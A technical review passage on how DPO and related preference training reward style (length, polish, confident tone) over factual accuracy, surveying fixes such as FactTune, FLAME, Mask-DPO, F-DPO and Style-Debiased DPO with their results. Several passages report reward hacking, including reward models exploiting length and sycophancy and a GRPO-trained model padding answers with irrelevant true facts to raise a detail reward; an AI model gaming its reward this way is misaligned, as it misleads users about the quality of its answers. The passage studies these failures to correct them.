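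A weight on polish does no harm as long as polished answers are also the accurate ones. When that changes, the weight causes errors that more data of the same kind doesn't remove. Moya and colleagues split the error after such a shift into two parts. One part comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from the weight a model would learn even from unlimited data, so it remains.

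One test of this used a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while other attributes, such as lobby size and the age of the building, were only correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, the model was 92% accurate on test pairs similar to the training data, 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer predicted quality, and 64% when they predicted the opposite. The model had therefore learned something about the attributes that mattered, since relying only on the others would have put it below 50% in the last test.

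### Pairs with a built-in difference in style

Chosen and rejected responses can differ in average style even if no labeller prefers one style. Developers can build a dataset cheaply by having a stronger model write every chosen response and a weaker model write every rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the two models' habits then predict the label across the whole dataset, even if the stronger model is better. If the stronger model uses more bullet points, a model trained with DPO will learn to use them. This bias can also be stronger in one domain, such as medical questions, than its average across the dataset.

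*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text about facts that change over time, then applied DPO with a prepared correct answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The aim was to suppress the model's errors, but a judge model classified 85.2% of the rejected answers as factually correct and different from the chosen ones only in style, such as length and wording.

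DPO lowered the model's accuracy on new facts from 89.2% to 62.0%, and on old facts from 87.8% to 85.5%. The model had already learned most of these facts, and DPO made it less likely to state them. A modified loss that treated rejected answers differently when they were factually correct raised accuracy on the same data, so the way DPO used those pairs probably caused the drop. These results come from a single training run with a language model as the judge, though DPO also reduced accuracy in two other model families.

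A second task was answering questions about long stories, and about two-thirds of the rejected answers were correct. With the original DPO paper's learning rate, DPO reduced accuracy from 56.2% to, at best, 52.8%, but it had little effect with a lower rate. A variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from both responses reached 57.3%, so differences in response length were part of the problem.

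### Length

Length is the easiest style feature to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two human preference datasets. The chosen responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lowering $\beta$ made them even longer.

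A small preference can have this effect because nothing in the data limits it. Suppose each extra token adds 0.01 to the implicit reward. A difference of 4 tokens then changes the predicted preference from 50% to 51%. But an answer with 75 extra tokens gains 0.75, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its probability relative to the shorter answer by about 1,800. Few comparisons involve answers that long, so the labels barely test whether the benefit continues.

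Park and colleagues add a length term to the reward gap in the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$, this term accounts for 0.5 of the gap during training, and the policy has to learn only the rest. Developers can also shorten answers by raising $\beta$, but this limits every other improvement too. At about the same answer length, the models trained with the length term had win rates close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summaries. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers, but that can't explain a difference between answers of the same length.

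Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss is sensitive to length because longer responses have lower probabilities, and the loss changes faster with a probability when it is low. However, this extra sensitivity cancels in the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, which are what training adjusts. Their conclusion still has support because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the same average change per token changes the reward more for a longer response. Their method, which gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, made answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO did. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length.

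A separate reward model doesn't avoid these problems. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* reports that explicit reward models also exploit length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

### Style features inside the model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for style in the internal activity of language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent this activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as flattery or list formatting. The researchers froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO's but without a reference policy.

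They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety, while "style" features concerned formatting, punctuation and the like. A higher loss means that the model separates chosen from rejected responses less well:

| Condition | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
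| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as switching off the alignment changes. In the larger model, it raised the loss nearly 6 times as much per feature. The style changes accounted for about 58% of the total improvement from training in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, compared with about 1% and 6% for the alignment changes. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new add-ons that couldn't use style features, TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one.

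This is good evidence that style helps to predict which UltraFeedback response was chosen, but weaker evidence about ordinary DPO. The add-on worked at a single layer and had no KL penalty. It also damaged the models' writing so badly that the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. A language model sorted the features into groups and agreed only moderately with human labels. The alignment group was also much broader than factual accuracy, so the ratios don't measure how much DPO favours style over facts.

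### Errors that confident answers hide

None of these experiments shows whether human labels are themselves biased. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so raters either missed these errors or gave them little weight.

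To test whether tone affects how many errors people notice, the researchers told the models to write either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts without seeing these instructions. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully checking 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

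The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones, so they missed more errors when the writing sounded confident. The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, but including them didn't change the conclusions much.

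This is a bias in the labels themselves. The crowdworkers missed the errors even though their task was to look for them, and someone who only has to pick the better answer has less reason to check. However, the researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard, and they knew what they were testing.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Better answers may simply sound more confident, so this doesn't show that people reward confidence for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This is preliminary evidence that training amplifies the preference for assertiveness. But Llama 2 also differed from those models in size, pre-training and instruction data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

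## Labels and training pairs that target factuality

In the original Berlin Wall dataset the true answer is always the polished one, so the labels fix only the sum of the two weights, $a + s = 2.2$. Developers can split that sum by adding data in which accuracy and polish come apart. Any one of these additions supplies the missing equation:

| Added evidence | Example | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs matched in style but not in truth | People pick a polished "1989" over a polished "1991" 90% of the time | $a = 2.2$ |
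| Ties, matched in truth but not in style | A polished "1989" and a plain "1989" each win half the time | $s = 0$ |
| Factuality labels | A developer relabels pairs of a plain "1989" and a polished "1991" so that the true answer wins 90% of the time | $a - s = 2.2$ |

In each case the weight on accuracy comes out at 2.2 and the weight on polish at 0.

Style-matched pairs work only if the judge can tell which answer is true. If labellers pick the true date in only 70% of these pairs, the weight on truth, $a$, is 0.85 and the remaining 1.35 is the weight on polish. Developers therefore usually have a program check the facts.

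Ties need no fact-checking, because a polished and a plain version of the same answer differ only in polish, even if the answer is false. But ties can't make the other labels more accurate. For example, one group of labellers preferred the polished false answer to the plain true one 60% of the time, and their labels gave weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 1.3 on polish. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and ten times as many ties as either, the weight on polish falls to about 0.2. The weight on accuracy also falls, to about 0.6, because these labellers picked the true answer in only 65% of the non-tied pairs.

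Factuality labels can also apply to single sentences, which helps when an answer gets one date right and another wrong. These labels isolate accuracy only if the true and false sentences are equally polished; otherwise the comparison still measures accuracy and polish together ($a + s$).

### Making factuality pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built factuality pairs without human labels. Their method, FactTune, works in four steps:

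1. The language model writes several answers to the same request, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into short claims, such as "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989".
3. A smaller language model checks each claim against a Wikipedia article. An answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8. This measure is called FActScore.
4. A program compares the answers two at a time and makes the higher-scoring one the chosen response. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs, and the program drops pairs with equal scores.

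DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

A second version of step 3 needs no Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a language model answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers are 1989, the claim scores 0.9. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether the claim matches the most common answer, so a biography's claim of 1991 could also score 0.9. It therefore rewards writing about subjects on which the model's answers are consistent, and a misconception that the model repeats consistently scores as well as a fact.

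Tian and colleagues tested both versions on people and medical conditions that did not appear in training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, where "Chat" is Meta's own RLHF version:

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Biography claims that are true | Medical claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
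| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| FactTune, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

FActScore produced both the training labels and these results, so the researchers also hired people to check answers from the Llama-1 versions. For biographies, the gain from FactTune with Wikipedia was 26 percentage points according to the human checkers and 25 according to FActScore. For medical answers, the gains were 18 and 27 points respectively, so FActScore overstated the improvement there.

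Training on the pairs also changed the model's style, although the program chose winners only by factuality. GPT-4 rated the Llama-1 FactTune model's answers as less conversational than the SFT model's for 77.5% of 40 questions. This is probably because plainer samples tended to contain fewer errors, so the winners also tended to be plainer.

### Factuality against following instructions

FactTune trained on one task at a time, but a general assistant also has to write stories and give advice. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B for both factuality and general instruction following. The SFT model rated how well each response followed its instruction, on a scale of 1 to 5, and a separate checker with access to documents measured the share of true claims. For requests that call for facts, such as a history of coffee, the researchers paired the most accurate response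 with the least accurate one. They discarded the pair if the two instruction-following ratings differed by more than 0.5. This matches the paired responses on everything the rating captures, including some of their style.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against ordinary DPO, which used only pairs ranked by instruction-following, and the average claims in a biography:

| Training | Win rate against ordinary DPO | True claims | False claims | Share true |
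|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| DPO, instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| DPO, factuality pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| DPO, both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Ordinary DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography, because longer and more detailed answers received higher instruction-following ratings. Training on factuality pairs alone removed false claims but produced a less helpful assistant. Training on both instruction-following and factuality pairs avoided most of this trade-off. The full FLAME method also changes the SFT stage by replacing human answers to factual requests with the pre-trained model's own answers.

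The conflict is not universal, since ordinary DPO raised the share of true claims from 38.6% to 41.6% on factual requests from AlpacaEval. Results also depend on which requests get factuality pairs. When Lin and colleagues made these pairs for every request, including requests for stories, biographies became slightly more accurate, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Credit for single sentences

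Suppose the chosen answer correctly says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 but wrongly says that construction began in 1951 (it began in 1961). The rejected answer wrongly says that the Wall fell in 1991 but correctly says that it divided East from West Berlin. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the false sentence about construction and lowers that of the true sentence about the division.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove both of these signals. An annotator model labels every sentence, and the loss keeps only the true sentences of the chosen response, $T_w$, and the false sentences of the rejected one, $F_l$:

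$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{s \in T_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} - \beta \sum_{s \in F_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the probability of a sentence given the prompt and the text before it. The sums no longer equal the implicit rewards of whole responses, so the derivation that connects DPO to the KL-penalised optimum doesn't cover this loss. A true sentence that follows a false one is still conditioned on the false one.

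Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others, on topics absent from training:

| Training | Sentences true, by the annotator | Claims true, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| DPO with the annotator's labels | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Mask-DPO cut the share of false sentences from 50.8% to 22.5% when scored by the same annotator that had supplied the training labels, but the share of false claims measured by FActScore fell only from 80.6% to 74.4%. Mask-DPO ranked first on both measures. The smaller gain is the safer estimate because the model had less opportunity to learn FActScore's biases.

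Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each topic. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% true sentences by the annotator's count, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

### Correcting the preference label

A coarser method needs only one bit per response, true or false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, call theirs F-DPO. If the chosen response is false and the rejected one true, F-DPO swaps them. It then trains with

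$$-\log \sigma\big(M - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big),$$

where $M$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the chosen response. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen response is true and the rejected one false, and 0 if both have the same label.

The swap makes the plain "1989" the preferred response instead of the polished "1991". The subtracted term then gives much more weight to pairs that differ in truth. In the main tests $\lambda$ was 100, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss subtracts 10 from the gap. Such a pair with a gap of 2.2 would have a weight of 0.10 in ordinary DPO, but here its weight is above 0.999. If every true-against-false pair reaches a gap of 10, then $a + s = 10$ and $a - s = 10$, so $a = 10$ and $s = 0$, which puts all the weight on accuracy. Pairs with equal labels can still teach the model to prefer polish.

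A gap of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about $10^{43}$. No measured preference justifies such a change, and the loss does little to stop the policy from moving far from the reference policy.

Chaduvula and colleagues started from a public preference dataset, had GPT-4o-mini label each response, and added fluent false versions of true answers. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models from 0 to 10 for factuality. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5:

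| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training, so the claim of consistent gains is too strong. For Qwen2.5-14B, DPO's figure was 8.0%. Swapping labels alone reduced it to 3.6%, the subtracted term alone reduced it to 3.2%, and both together reduced it to 0.8%.

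These figures are weaker evidence because the same model was both labeller and judge, although its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8). The judge also let qualities other than factuality affect its factuality scores. In a published example, it rated two responses to a request for help breaking an agency's encryption. It gave the one that agreed to help 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal, and it gave the refusal 9.

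On AlpacaEval prompts, F-DPO changed the share of low-scoring answers by at most 2 points in either direction. A stronger result comes from TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions need no judge. Qwen2.5-14B's score there was 50.0% at baseline, 58.5% with F-DPO and 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

### Pairs that differ only in style

To make a tie, a developer can take a good answer and rewrite it in another style without changing its facts. DPO needs a winner, so training labels each version the winner half the time. The average loss on a tie with implicit reward gap $M$ is

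$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(M) + \log \sigma(-M)\big],$$

which is lowest at $M = 0$. If the model already gives both versions the same reward, the tie changes nothing.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when training on all of them would cost too much. They first train with DPO, then measure the gap on every candidate tie. Under their assumptions, the expected reduction in reliance on style is proportional to

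$$M \tanh(M/2).$$

A tie with a gap of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5, so the simplest rule is to keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. A rule that needs more compute estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients and the curvature of the loss. Unlike the size of the gap, this estimate can identify ties that would make the problem worse. Moya and colleagues report that selected ties reduced reliance on style about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

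The formula assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features and that style differences are normally distributed. It also assumes that the ties are labelled correctly. If a rewrite accidentally changes 1989 to 1991, a model that has learned the date may correctly show a large gap between the two versions. The selection rule will then favour this faulty tie, and training will teach the model to treat the two dates as equally good.

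Yamamoto and Kawahara needed no rewriting, because most of their rejected answers were already correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. Style-Debiased DPO reverses the label on these pairs. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. The loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
-\log \sigma(M) &\quad \text{if the rejected answer is wrong,}\\
-\tfrac{p}{1-p}\log \sigma(-M) &\quad \text{if it is correct.}
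\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose two pairs in five contain a wrong rejected answer, so $p = 0.4$ and the reversed pairs have a weight of 2/3. At the start of training, the two ordinary pairs each push the weight on the chosen answers' style up by one unit and the three reversed pairs each push it down by 2/3, so the total is zero. The two ordinary pairs still push towards accuracy. Random labels could not cancel the push on style at the start, because a tie exerts no push until a gap has appeared.

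The cancellation is exact only for the first step, averaged over the dataset, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The version used in training also penalises the model if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. If the judge mistakes a wrong rejected answer for a correct one, training pushes the model towards that wrong answer.

Ordinary DPO had lowered accuracy on facts that change over time, but Style-Debiased DPO raised it from 89.2% to 98.7% for new facts and from 87.8% to 97.6% for old ones. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.2% at the best point in training and was 58.0% at the end. Filtering out the correct rejected answers instead of reversing them gave a best result of 55.8%, so the reversal itself seems to matter. The result on changing facts comes from one training run, while the gain on stories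 held on average across three.

### Offline pairs and online rewards

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared offline DPO with online reinforcement learning for long factual answers. They first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and checks them against web search results.

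Each DPO training pair came from ten responses sampled for the same prompt. It consisted of the two responses with the largest difference in precision, the share of claims that are true, among pairs within about 10% of each other in length. More accurate responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and without the length limit, DPO made the model's answers much shorter.

For online training they used GRPO with the reward

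$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W,$$

where $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ the number of all claims. $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging helpfulness against the starting model:

| Training | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
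|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

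Chen and colleagues mainly compare DPO with GRPO trained on precision and relevance, which has a win rate 16.6 points higher. But the DPO pairs contained no signal about relevance, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone. Its win rate is only 5.7 points above DPO's, although it also leads by 1.9 points in precision and 4.3 true claims per answer. Online training did better even though it checked fewer answers, about 16,000 (one pass over about 4,000 prompts with four answers each) compared with about 40,000 for the offline pairs. The comparison includes no run in which DPO's pairs also matched or rewarded relevance, so it remains open whether DPO would then catch up.

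The row for precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add true statements that did not answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance reduced this behaviour, but it returned when the weight on detail rose to 0.1.

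### Errors in the checker

All of these methods except rewritten ties treat a checker's verdict as the truth. Random errors by the checker weaken the training signal, but systematic errors change what the model learns. For example, if a checker marks every claim missing from Wikipedia as false, the model learns to leave out true facts about obscure people.

Small changes to a checker can matter as much as the loss. Lin and colleagues tried to improve theirs by skipping sentences that contain no facts, such as "Of course", but the share of true claims in biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the program that picked out these sentences made too many mistakes. In Gu and colleagues' tests, FactTune and plain DPO used the same loss and differed mainly in the checker behind their labels. Their results differed by 11.6 points by the annotator's count, more than the 9.1 points that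 masking added.

Testing with a different checker helps, but two automatic checkers can miss the same errors. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, but both followed the VeriScore procedure. They did not include a human check because of the cost, which they estimated at about $4 per response.

### Precision from saying less

A model can raise its share of true claims by making fewer claims. Mask-DPO raised the share in biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%, but true claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. False claims fell more, from 31.6 to 15.2. FactTune reached a similar share, 38.0%, while keeping 15.9 true claims. A reader who wants a full biography might prefer FactTune's version, although it contains nine more false claims than Mask-DPO's.

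Leaving things out is sometimes the right behaviour. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, Lin and colleagues' ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. For a well-known actor, both gave detailed and mostly correct answers. A precision score alone can't distinguish this selective omission from general brevity, so it is more informative to report true claims and helpfulness as well, as Chen and colleagues do.

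### Facts the model does not know

Yamamoto and Kawahara write a model's accuracy as the chance that it has stored a fact, multiplied by the chance that it outputs a stored fact when prompted. If a model has stored 70% of the facts and outputs 80% of those, its accuracy is 56%. Outputting more of the stored facts could raise its accuracy to at most 70%.

Their experiment on changing facts fits this account. The model answered 8.6% of the questions correctly at first, 88.5% after further pre-training on text about the facts, and 98.2% after Style-Debiased DPO. The preference pairs contained correct answers, so the model might have learned some facts directly from them. But ordinary DPO on the same correct answers lowered accuracy to 73.8%, which suggests that exposure to those answers was not the main cause of the gain.

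Preference pairs can make a model less factual when the chosen answers contain facts it doesn't know. In a pilot study on biographies with Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues ranked the model's own answers by FActScore and trained on them with DPO. After this training, 41.6% of the model's claims were true. When they instead used more accurate answers, written with access to documents, as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, the share fell to 23.5%, and false claims rose from 20.7 to 34.9 per biography. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model learned to state details it didn't know.

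Gu and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave the model a reference document for the chosen answers only. The share of true sentences fell from 49.2% in the untrained model to 39.4%. In both studies, however, the chosen and rejected answers came from different set-ups, so DPO may also have learned a consistent difference in style, such as the level of detail.

Gu and colleagues offer evidence that preference training changes a model's knowledge. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the most accurate. They argue that if training only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up as the number of samples grows. With one sample, the original model scored 47.8% and Mask-DPO scored 70.7%; with 256, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. The gap shrank from 22.9 points to 13.1 but did not close, though it might have shrunk further with more samples. The score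 is also the share of sentences that are true, so a model that learned to make fewer risky statements would keep an advantage.

Their other experiment is more convincing. Training on the topics closest to the test topics in the model's internal representations gave 73.4% true sentences, compared with 68.9% for the most distant topics. Training on two random halves of the data gave results only 0.6 points apart. Gu and colleagues suggest that training reduces confusion between related topics. That would change how the model organises its knowledge without adding new facts about the test topics, because the training data contained no questions about them.

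Preference pairs can teach a model a new fact if the chosen answer contains it. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite earlier work that edits single facts this way, with the outdated fact as the rejected response. FactTune provides the clearest evidence on facts outside the pairs. Its Wikipedia version raised the number of true claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 for people who did not appear in training, so the extra facts must have come from what Llama-2 had already learned.
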